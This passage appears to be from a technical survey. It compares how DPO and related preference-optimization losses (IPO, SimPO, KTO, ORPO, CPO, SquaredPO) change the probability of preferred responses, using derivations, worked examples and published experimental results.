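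The constant does control when the push fades. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair on which the reference has a margin of −20, so it gives the worse answer a far higher probability. The weight starts at $0.5\beta$ and falls to $0.12\beta$ by the time the margin reaches zero, although the model has only just come to assign the two answers equal probability. On a pair with a reference margin of +20, the weight also starts at $0.5\beta$, although the model already ranks that pair correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the reference as anchoring the model through the model's margin relative to its own, which acts as a gradient weight. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the stopping point: a DPO step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance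 that the current model implies. At the start, when model and reference are identical, the implied chance is one half for every response.

The reference can still change the direction of the step for a whole batch, because each pair has its own constant and therefore its own weight. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), removing the reference from DPO unbalances the preferred and dispreferred responses, since they often differ in length and longer responses have larger log-probabilities in absolute value. This imbalance also affects the pairs' weights. Consider two pairs in which every token has a probability of one half. In one pair the preferred response has 200 tokens and the dispreferred one 100; in the other the lengths are reversed. The raw margins are −69 and +69. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no reference, the weights would be $0.999\beta$ and $0.001\beta$, so the update would depend almost entirely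 on the pair with the longer preferred response. The reference removes this difference at the start of training, and SimPO instead removes it by dividing each log-probability by the response's length. SimPO doesn't lose a lower bound on the preferred response's probability by dropping the reference, because DPO's loss doesn't provide one.

### Responses sampled from the reference lose log-probability

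The reference is usually also the model from which training starts, and this has a consequence that doesn't depend on the loss. Draw responses from the reference model and average the change in their log-probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0.$$

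The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over reference samples is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1$, whose logarithm is zero. (This KL divergence is the reverse of the one in the RLHF objective, which averages over the trained model's responses.) The derivation doesn't use the training objective, so any change to the model's probabilities, whether from DPO, PPO, or random noise added to the parameters, lowers the mean log-probability of the starting model's own responses.

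In an example with three possible responses, A is better than B and B is better than C. Training changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so B becomes less likely even though it is the preferred response when paired with C.

| | A | B | C | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +0.34 | −0.41 | −0.69 | |
| Share of reference samples | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.092 |
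| Share of the better of two samples | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | +0.14 |
| Share of the worse of two samples | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.32 |

The trained model is clearly better than the reference, yet the average log-probability of reference samples has fallen. Some fall is unavoidable because the mean change is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. If we draw pairs of samples from the reference and label the better one preferred, keeping pairs of identical responses, the preferred responses gain 0.14 on average and the dispreferred ones lose 0.32. The average of these two changes is again −0.092, because every sample is labelled either preferred or dispreferred. For pairs sampled from the reference, the two mean changes must therefore add up to $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so the preferred responses can rise on average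 only if the dispreferred ones fall by more.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity to argue that likelihoods should decrease under DPO. The implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is zero when training begins, and its average over reference samples must end up negative. The paper connects this to the preferred responses by noting that developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on those responses alone. If the reference model's outputs have the same distribution as the preferred responses, the preferred responses are in effect reference samples, and their average implicit reward has to fall.

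The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. In the run that began with supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both summaries fell while the margin between them grew. In the run without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred summaries' reward stayed above zero. The identity applies to the second run too, so the untuned model's own continuations must have lost log-probability on average. The preferred summaries were probably not typical of what that model would write, so their log-probability could still rise.

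Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, replied that preferred responses seldom have exactly the reference's distribution. Developers typically sample both responses from the reference, so the preferred ones are a selected half of the samples, as in the third row of the table. It is unclear whether even a model fine-tuned only on preferred responses reproduces their distribution. They accept that the probability of preferred responses often falls anyway, and conclude that several factors contribute, including the amount of data, the similarity of the two responses and the model's capacity.

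One of Tajwar and colleagues' toy problems supports this. The responses were sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and both responses in each pair came from the reference model. When they trained on few prompts with IPO, the probability of the preferred responses rose and that of the dispreferred ones fell. With more prompts, both fell. The identity permits both outcomes, so it can't explain why the number of prompts mattered. Interference between the updates for different prompts is a more likely reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

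### Fine-tuning first leaves little room to rise

The argument from *From r to Q* doesn't need the assumption that Tajwar and colleagues dispute. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses maximises their mean log-probability, and likelihood displacement is defined as a fall in this mean. If developers continue fine-tuning until the mean stops rising, the model is at a maximum, at least a local one. Any small step from there, under any objective, leaves the mean unchanged or lowers it. The gradient vectors $s_w$ sum to zero over the dataset, so a step has no first-order effect on the mean, and at a maximum the second-order effect can't raise it. The argument therefore requires only that fine-tuning has stopped improving the model's fit to the preferred responses, not that the model matches their distribution.

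Fine-tuning in practice often stops earlier. Razin and colleagues trained their models for one pass over the preferred tokens, which they call common practice, and the probability of those tokens may still have room to rise after that. The possible gain is limited in any case, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. In their run with "No" and "Never", "No" began at a probability of 0.85, so its log-probability could have risen by at most 0.16, but it fell by about 4.4.

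Longer responses show a similar pattern. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares the distribution of log-probabilities before and after DPO, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model. Before DPO, most preferred and dispreferred responses have log-probabilities near the high end of the range. Afterwards, far fewer do. Some other parts of the range gain responses, but the mean log-probability over the test set is lower for both types.

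The probability of preferred responses can also fall without prior fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt runs on base models that had not been fine-tuned, and the preferred token's probability still fell. In their account, which they present as a refinement of the explanation in *From r to Q*, fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes a fall more or less unavoidable, but gradient overlap can cause one in a model without that fine-tuning.

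It also matters whether developers fine-tune on the preferred responses in the preference dataset or on unrelated data. Tajwar and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations with responses from GPT-3.5, and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. The probability of the preferred responses rose and that of the dispreferred ones fell. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on another preference benchmark, AlpacaFarm, both probabilities fell. They explain the difference by noting that UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which makes the answers easier to tell apart, and that the larger model had the capacity to use this. The Mistral model had also not been fine-tuned on the preferred UltraFeedback responses, so their probability may have had more room to rise. The two runs differ in too many ways to tell how much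 each difference contributed.

Comparisons with ORPO need particular care because ORPO has no separate fine-tuning stage and does that learning during preference training. Suppose the preferred responses have a mean log-probability of −150 under the base model. Fine-tuning raises this to −110, and DPO then lowers it to −125. ORPO starts from the base model and raises it to −120. If each method is plotted from its own starting point, DPO shows a fall of 15 and ORPO a rise of 30, though the final values differ by only 5. A rising ORPO curve therefore isn't enough to show that its loss is better at keeping the probability of preferred responses high. To show that, researchers would have to start both methods from the same model, or at least report the final log-probabilities next to those of the base model.

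### Which penalties on distance resist the fall

The RLHF objective does charge for moving away from the reference, and DPO's derivation starts from that objective, so it is odd that the loss offers so little protection. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found an explanation. The same loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses that occur in the dataset. Other responses can then gain any amount of probability without charge. (PPO estimates its penalty on whatever the model has just written, so it isn't confined to a dataset's pairs.)

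Their analysis covers a general class of penalties. Let $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which a response's probability has changed. An f-divergence charges each response $f(t)$ and averages over the reference model's probabilities:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t).$$

The usual KL penalty is the case $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another $f$ gives the loss

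$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big),$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ belong to the preferred and dispreferred responses. For KL, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, the ones cancel, and the result is DPO. The derivation works only if the best model gives every response some probability. Pipano and colleagues show that, as long as $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, this requires the limit to be minus infinity. Earlier work had also demanded that $f$ be convex, which turns out to be unnecessary.

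A second condition concerns the fall itself. Consider the objective whose penalty covers only the dataset, and suppose that some response outside it has a reward at least as high as those of the pair. This is usually plausible, since a prompt has only two responses in the dataset and a vast number outside. Moving probability from the pair to that outside response loses no reward and incurs no charge. The optimal model therefore keeps probability on a pair's response only where this lowers the penalty, which means never beyond the value $c$ at which $f$ is smallest:

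$$\pi(y \mid x) \le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For the KL penalty, $c = 1/e \approx 0.37$, so both responses lose at least 63% of their probability. For $\chi$PO, a variant that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, $c$ is about 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if it reaches its minimum at 1 or above.

This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. With $c = 1$ the bound becomes $\pi \le \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which no longer forces the probability to fall by a fixed factor but still allows it to fall by any amount. Pipano and colleagues prove only that the condition is necessary, as they acknowledge. Their argument also covers only exact optima, not the path of training. Since DPO's loss follows equally well from the original objective, the bound shows that the loss is compatible with a large fall, but not that every DPO run must end in one.

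Their own choice is $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and isn't convex. It gives the SquaredPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\right)$$

This is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response. When the preferred response's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which Pipano and colleagues interpret as stronger regularisation that counteracts the fall. The update weights give a more mixed picture. Writing $a = \log t$ for a response's change in log-probability, the ratio is

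$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{(1 - a_w)\,e^{-a_w}}{(1 - a_l)\,e^{-a_l}}.$$

If the preferred response has lost 5 and the dispreferred one 4, the ratio is 3.3. This is above the band of 1.2 to 1.875 in the earlier worked example, so the step would raise the probability of both responses, while DPO's ratio of 1 would lower both. If the losses are swapped, the ratio is 0.3, which is worse for the preferred response than DPO's. In that case, SquaredPO relies on stopping early. At $\beta = 0.01$, if the preferred response is back where it started and the dispreferred one has lost 5.5, the weight on the dispreferred response falls to less than 1% of its initial value, compared with 97% under DPO.

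Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs (passes over the data) with DPO and with SquaredPO, updating only small matrices added to the model. After one epoch, the probability of the preferred responses had fallen under both losses, but it fell less under SquaredPO and without DPO's most extreme drops. They then tracked the individual responses whose probability had fallen in the first epoch, both in this model and in a much smaller one, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback.

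| Of the preferred responses that fell in epoch one | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama on TL;DR: fell again in epoch two | 99.99% | 10.91% |
| Llama on TL;DR: fell in every epoch to the fourth | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen on UltraFeedback: fell again in epoch two | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Qwen on UltraFeedback: fell in every epoch to the fourth | 35.57% | 1.64% |

The percentages show only the direction of each change, not its size, so a response whose probability has stopped falling may still be far less probable than it was at the start. Even so, the difference on TL;DR is very large, though it is hard to tell which feature of SquaredPO produced it. Both losses used $\beta = 0.01$, a standard value for DPO, but at that value SquaredPO stops after a far smaller change. Some of the gain may come from that alone, and a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would have helped to separate this effect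 from that of the loss's other features.

SimPO also amounts to DPO with a different $\beta$ for each response, as Pipano and colleagues observe, but its $\beta$ depends only on the response's length and stays fixed throughout training. SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't include a response's starting probability and can't respond to a fall from that point, as SquaredPO's can.

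## Side-by-side training runs of IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO

In most published runs, IPO and SimPO lower the probability of preferred responses, as DPO does. Objectives with an extra supervised term for the preferred response usually raise it. ORPO has such a term, but it can still lower the probability when the term comparing the two responses is weighted heavily enough. There is little evidence on KTO, because neither of the two broadest side-by-side studies included it.

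### Nine objectives on the same summaries

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine objectives on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Every run made one pass over the data with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and batches of 16 pairs, and updated only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen model. The curves show log-probabilities on held-out pairs, so any fall they show extends to pairs the model didn't see in training.

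DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both summaries, the dispreferred one's by more. So did R-DPO, a variant that corrects for the difference in length between the two responses. This correction is a fixed number for each pair, so, like the reference model's margin, it changes the size of a step but not its direction. IPO and SimPO also lowered both log-probabilities, measured as averages per token. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) raised the preferred summary's log-probability and lowered the dispreferred one's. The remaining four objectives, CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, consistently raised the preferred summary's log-probability. All four compare the two responses but also separately push up the probability of the preferred one.

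Yuan and colleagues describe these directions without distinguishing between the two models, and they publish curves without giving numbers for the size of each change. The directions are still informative if we sort eight of the objectives by whether they use a reference model and whether they separately push up the probability of preferred responses.

| | No separate push on the preferred response | Separate push on the preferred response |
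|---|---|---|
| Reference model | DPO, R-DPO, IPO: fell | DPOP: rose |
| No reference model | SimPO: fell | CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF: rose |

Whether the preferred summary's probability rises or falls depends on whether the objective has a separate term that pushes it up, not on whether it uses a reference model. SimPO and CPO both lack a reference model, yet SimPO lowered the probability and CPO raised it. DPO and DPOP both have one, yet DPO lowered the probability and DPOP raised it. Fixed offline data isn't enough to cause a fall either, since all nine objectives trained on the same fixed pairs and some still raised the probability.

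These runs also limit how much of the decline the starting model can explain. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses leaves their probability little room to rise, but Yuan and colleagues did no fine-tuning before preference training. DPO, IPO and SimPO still lowered the probability of the preferred summaries, while CPO and its relatives raised it from the same starting models, so it did have room to rise.

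Skipping the fine-tuning stage probably made the rising curves steeper, though. Almost any supervised training on TL;DR summaries will raise their probability under a model that has never been fine-tuned on them. If the model had first gone through a full round of fine-tuning, CPO might only have kept the probability of the preferred summaries level.

### The strength of the extra push

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) is the simplest of the four to analyse. It drops DPO's reference model and adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response:

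$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M) - \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x), \qquad \frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)}.$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the value they list for DPO, the ratio of the update weights was 21 at a margin of zero and could not fall below 11. In the earlier worked example, ratios between 1.2 and 1.875 raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. CPO's ratio would be far above that range, so it would raise the probability of both.

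SLiC-HF is milder at first, with a ratio of 2 until the margin reaches a target, which was 1 in these runs. After that, only the supervised term remains. RRHF compares per-token averages and drops the comparison as soon as the model ranks the pair correctly. DPOP is identical to DPO while the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that point, DPOP adds a penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the penalty weight of 50 that Yuan and colleagues used, their version of the formula gives a ratio of 501. DPOP therefore comes close to setting a floor under the preferred response's probability, which no pure margin loss does.

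SPPO has no supervised term and still separated the responses. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the loss pulls the preferred log-probability towards a large positive target, $1/\beta$, and the dispreferred one towards $-1/\beta$. The ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{1/\beta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{1/\beta + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)}.$$

With $1/\beta = 1000$ and log-probabilities of −100 for the preferred response and −105 for the dispreferred one, the ratio is 1.23. If the dispreferred response falls to −205, the ratio rises to 1.38. Training pushes the dispreferred response down less as it becomes less probable, and a ratio slightly above 1 may be enough to make the two probabilities separate instead of falling together.

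*DPO-Shift* supports this with a still smaller change to DPO. It multiplies the dispreferred response's term in the loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1, and keeps the reference model and the data. The ratio becomes $1/f$, or 1.33 for $f = 0.75$. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B gave the preferred responses a higher probability after this training than after ordinary DPO, but it moved the margin in the right direction on a slightly smaller share of pairs.

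In the same experiment, the gradient overlap before preference training was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs. Weakening the push on the dispreferred response helps the preferred one only on those pairs, and hurts it where the overlap is negative. The measurements also imply that an ordinary DPO step on a single pair would lower the probability of the dispreferred response for 81.7% of the pairs and raise the probability of both responses for the other 18.3%. The average probability of preferred responses can therefore fall under DPO even if DPO alone would raise it on a sizeable minority of pairs.

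### IPO and SimPO on other models

Chen and colleagues ran a second broad comparison, mainly on UltraFeedback, with Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted the likelihoods during training, along with the ratio of the weights and the band that ratio would need to stay in.

On Pythia-410M, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell. SimPO's ratio stayed closer to the band but drifted towards its edges at times, with mixed results. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO, IPO and SimPO all lowered the log-probability of the preferred response over long stretches of training. On both models, CPO's ratio tended towards the upper edge of the band or beyond, and the log-probabilities of both responses could rise together. CPO's band was wide because its gradients overlapped relatively little, but its supervised term was strong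 enough to push the ratio out of it.

Chen and colleagues describe the larger models less fully. DPO lowered the probability of both responses on Mistral-7B, and on Qwen2.5-7B the probability of the preferred response gradually fell. For SimPO on Mistral-7B, they say only that rebalancing the weights brought the curves closer to separating. Their clear statements about IPO are limited to the two Pythia models.

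Chen and colleagues observe that the drifts were more pronounced in Pythia-2.8B than in Pythia-410M. I wouldn't attribute this to model size, because the training setups also differed. They trained Pythia-2.8B with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, about 170 times the $6 \times 10^{-7}$ they used for Pythia-410M, and they updated only adapters in the larger model but all the parameters of the smaller one. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate, but Pythia-2.8B's was also more than 300 times the $3 \times 10^{-7}$ used to train Mistral-7B with adapters.

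Benchmark scores for the DPO run on Mistral-7B collapsed after one epoch, while a two-epoch run scored normally. The steep fall in the probability of preferred responses in the one-epoch run may therefore be due as much to unstable training as to the DPO loss.

The two comparisons are fairly good evidence that IPO behaves like DPO, because different groups found the same direction of change on different data, with models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In the toy problem of Tajwar and colleagues, however, IPO raised the probability of preferred responses when there were few prompts. SimPO's results were similar overall but mixed on Pythia-410M. This fits the theory, in which SimPO's ratio depends on the lengths of the responses in each pair.

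### KTO and other losses with separate terms

Yuan et al. and Chen et al. derive KTO's update weights but plot no curves for it, and Razin et al. left KTO to future work. The closest thing to a measurement is a warning from Ethayarajh et al. about high learning rates. It implies that KTO can lower the probability of preferred responses, but we can't tell from it how often this happens at the recommended settings.

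It is tempting to fill the gap with results from other objectives that treat the two responses separately. Chen and colleagues trained several, and one of them, DIL-BCE, did well. It comes from work on imitation learning, and its weights are

$$d_w = \sigma(-r_w), \qquad d_l = \sigma(r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are again the changes in log-probability from the reference model. On Mistral-7B it suppressed the dispreferred response while keeping the preferred one roughly level. On Qwen2.5-7B it was also more stable than DPO.

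KTO's weights follow a bell curve instead. In the worked example, the pair's gradients have lengths of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, and we assume here that they stay fixed. DPO, DIL-BCE and KTO with equal constants all begin with a ratio of 1, so all three lower the preferred response's probability at first. Their later behavior depends on how quickly the ratio climbs to 1.2, the lower edge of the band.

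| Objective | Dispreferred response's loss when the preferred one stops falling | Preferred response's loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | about 0.3 | about 0.03 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$, baseline zero | about 9 | about 1 |
| DPO | it never stops | 0.19 for every unit lost by the dispreferred response |

KTO recovers in this example, but its dip is about forty times deeper than DIL-BCE's. The recovery also depends on the dispreferred response falling faster than the preferred one. Updates on other pairs may lower both by the same amount, in which case KTO's ratio stays at 1 however far they fall. DIL-BCE's ratio would reach 7.4 once both log-probabilities had fallen by 2, which would push the preferred response strongly back up. Good training curves for DIL-BCE are therefore only weak evidence about how KTO behaves.

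Another objective in the same comparison shows that separate terms guarantee nothing. DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) gives the preferred response a constant weight of 1. If $t$ is the factor by which the dispreferred response's probability has changed since the reference, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{2}{t} - 1.$$

DDRO's ratio starts at 1, reaches 3 when the dispreferred response has lost half its probability, and reaches 19 when it has lost nine tenths. In a 200-token response, halving the probability takes an average drop of less than half a percent per token. The loss therefore stops pushing down the dispreferred response almost as soon as its probability begins to fall, and what remains is close to supervised fine-tuning. On Pythia-2.8B, Chen and colleagues found the ratio visibly outside the band, and the probabilities of the two responses failed to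 separate. They don't say whether the ratio was above or below the band, but the formula suggests it was above if the dispreferred response's probability had fallen.

I expect the probability of preferred responses to fall early in KTO training, but the fall will often be limited and will sometimes reverse. I base this prediction on the formula, and published training curves could easily prove it wrong.

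### ORPO's own curves

Hong and colleagues, who introduced ORPO, plotted its log-probabilities during training. They first trained OPT-350M with $\lambda$, the weight of the comparison between the two responses, set to 1. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses stayed close to those from supervised fine-tuning alone, while those of the dispreferred responses fell. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$, and whether the log-probabilities rose or fell depended on the value.

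| $\lambda$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ for similar responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | rose | did not fall | 11 |
| 0.5 | rose | fell | 3 |
| 1 | fell | fell, by more | 2 |

The ratios in the last column come from the formula for ORPO's weights, assuming responses of equal length and equal odds with a typical token probability of one half. The ratios fall in the order the band theory predicts. The probabilities of both responses rise at a high ratio, move apart at a middling one, and fall at a low one. A band with its lower edge between 2 and 3 and its upper edge between 3 and 11 would account for all three runs. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theory, because the band moves during training and nobody measured it in these runs.

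The run at $\lambda = 1$ shows that a supervised term does not always keep the probability of the preferred response from falling. ORPO keeps its supervised term at full strength at every value of $\lambda$, yet the probability still fell once the comparison term was strong enough. The direction depends on the balance between the two terms. In practice the balance usually favours the preferred response, because Hong and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.1$ for their Mistral-7B model.

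All of these curves come from ORPO's inventors, and neither of the broad comparisons includes ORPO. CPO provides some independent support. It also combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison of preferred and rejected responses, uses no reference model, and raised the probability of the preferred response in both broad comparisons. The missing fine-tuning stage also makes ORPO's rising curves look better than they otherwise would.

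### Adding a supervised term to SimPO

Several newer objectives try to stop the fall under SimPO. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, argue that SimPO, as a pure margin loss, makes models "unlearn" good answers. Their objective, also called SLIME, has no reference model and consists of three parts:

- a supervised term on the preferred response, with weight 0.1;
- a penalty on any token of the dispreferred response whose probability becomes very low;
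- a comparison of the two average log-probabilities, which fades as the margin grows and stops completely at 1.5 per token.

With their settings, the supervised term adds little weight to the preferred response. Consider two responses of equal length in which every token has probability one half. Differentiating the loss gives the preferred response a weight of about 1.29, with 0.1 from the supervised term and 1.19 from the comparison. The dispreferred response has a weight of about 1.16, because the penalty slightly reduces the comparison's contribution. The ratio of the two weights is 1.11, at which the preferred response's probability would still fall in the worked example.

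The protection grows later in training. If a token of the dispreferred response drops to a probability of 0.01 while the margin is still near zero, the penalty outweighs the comparison and raises that token's probability again. When the margin reaches 1.5 per token, the loss raises the preferred response directly and no longer pushes the dispreferred one down. Many pairs may never reach that margin, because over 200 tokens it amounts to 300 in summed log-probability.

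Afanasyev and Iov trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. They report benchmark scores but no log-probabilities. They infer unlearning indirectly, from SimPO models sometimes scoring below the fine-tuned models they started from. DPO's results weaken this argument, because DPO is also a margin loss without a supervised term, yet it mostly scored above the starting models. Poorly chosen SimPO settings could explain the low scores just as well. Removing the supervised term from SLIME lowered its scores, which is a reason to keep the term, but the experiment doesn't show whether the probability of preferred responses rose or fell with or without it.

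### Why the curves are hard to compare

Whether a curve rises or falls can depend on how researchers average the log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues plot per-token averages for IPO and SimPO, and summed log-probabilities for the other objectives. The two measures move in the same direction for a single response, but they can move in opposite directions for a whole dataset. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 20-token preferred response by 2 and lowers that of a 200-token one by 10. The mean change in the sum is −4, which counts as likelihood displacement. The changes per token are +0.1 and −0.05, so the per-token plot would show a mean rise of 0.025. Such a reversal is less likely in TL;DR, where the summaries are short, than in UltraFeedback. Even so, the IPO and SimPO curves don't measure likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

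A further problem with IPO is that it has two versions. Yuan and colleagues used TRL's per-token version, but their list of settings omits its regularisation strength, so we can't calculate how far the runs were from the target at which IPO should stop lowering the preferred response's probability. Chen and colleagues write the loss with summed log-probabilities, as in the original proposal. If their code follows their formula, the two comparisons cover both versions, and the preferred response's probability fell under both.

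Neither comparison can show which objective causes the largest fall. A run with a low learning rate, or a loss whose gradient shrinks quickly, may show a small fall because it has barely moved the model. Suppose two runs each lower the preferred response's log-probability by 10, but one has widened the margin by 20 and the other by 100. Per unit of margin, the fall in the first run is five times as large. Plotting the preferred log-probability against the margin instead of training steps would remove much of the effect of how far each run has moved the model. It would also make the choice of $\beta$ less important, since $\beta$ largely determines how far the margin grows before the gradient shrinks.

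Yuan and colleagues used one learning rate for all objectives, but this doesn't make training equally strong in every run. SimPO divides its gradient by the response length and DPO doesn't. An optimiser such as AdamW cancels most of a constant difference in scale, but not differences in how quickly each loss's gradient shrinks. Tuning the learning rate for each objective would be fairer to users who care about the final model, but it would make differences in the curves harder to attribute to the loss.

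Results also depend on when the probabilities are measured. Chen and colleagues found that runs often enter the separating regime only after an initial period in which the preferred response's probability may fall. With CPO on Mistral-7B, the probabilities of both responses fell for short intervals even after they had rebalanced its weights. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss such dips, and stopping early might show a fall that would later reverse.

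Held-out pairs are more reliable evidence than training pairs, because supervised terms can raise the probability of training responses by making the model memorise them. On TL;DR, the probability of preferred responses also rises on held-out pairs under CPO and its relatives, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *DPO-Shift* shows that the fall under DPO also occurs on test data.

### Verdict for each objective

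The strength of evidence in this table refers only to the direction of the change in the preferred response's probability, not to the size of the change or its effect on output quality.

| Objective | Observed direction of the preferred response | Conditions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Usually falls | TL;DR and UltraFeedback; models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters; with and without prior fine-tuning | Strong, with known exceptions such as the Mistral-7B run of Tajwar and colleagues |
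| IPO | Usually falls | Per-token version on TL;DR with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B; also Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B | Moderate: two groups agree, but the settings are incomplete |
| SimPO | Usually falls | Same TL;DR runs; falls on Pythia-2.8B, mixed on Pythia-410M | Moderate: the direction varies more than for IPO |
| KTO | No curve in either broad comparison | Ethayarajh and colleagues warn of a fall when the learning rate is too high | Weak: mostly inference from the update weights |
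| ORPO | Rises at small $\lambda$, can fall at $\lambda = 1$ | OPT-350M, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback; no separate fine-tuning first | Limited: curves from its inventors only, with indirect support from CPO |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Rises | TL;DR without prior fine-tuning; CPO also on both Pythia models | Moderate for CPO, limited for the others |
| SPPO | Rises while the dispreferred response falls | TL;DR without prior fine-tuning | Limited: one comparison |

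## Changing where the responses come from: fixed pairs, on-policy pairs and online DPO

The side-by-side comparisons changed the loss but kept the same data, so they can't show how much the data contribute to the fall in the preferred responses' probability. Other experiments keep the loss and change the data. They provide evidence on two claims that people often merge when they blame "offline data". The first is that the probability falls because the model didn't generate the responses itself, and the second is that it falls because training uses the same pairs throughout. The evidence against the first claim is fairly strong. The second is harder to settle, partly because replacing the pairs during training also changes what a fall means.

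*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides a baseline for fixed data. It reports a run that trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, old language model, with DPO for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements on assistant replies that other models wrote.

| Epoch | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
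| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The preferred replies lost 0.79 for each unit of margin gained between epochs 1 and 100, and 0.37 per unit after that. The fall slowed relative to the margin but didn't reverse.

### Refusal training on the model's own answers

Razin and colleagues tested DPO on pairs of answers written by the model being trained. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both answers had the same label, a small reward model chose between them.

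The preferred answers lost log-probability, and both models became much less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training rewarded only refusals, so the tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness that often occurs in safety training can't explain this result.

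For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. On such a pair, DPO favours one wording of a refusal over another, much as it favoured "No" over "Never" in the single-token runs. If both refusals lose probability, it can go to an answer that complies. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, the preferred answers lost probability and the refusal rate dropped. The drop in refusals is harder to explain for the pairs with two non-refusals, since the loss there acts directly only on compliant answers.

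They then replaced the model's own answers with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, written by a range of other models and labelled by people. DPO on these pairs raised the log-probability of the preferred responses, and the refusal rate didn't drop. If using other models' responses caused the fall, the log-probability should have fallen with the gold responses and risen with the model's own answers.

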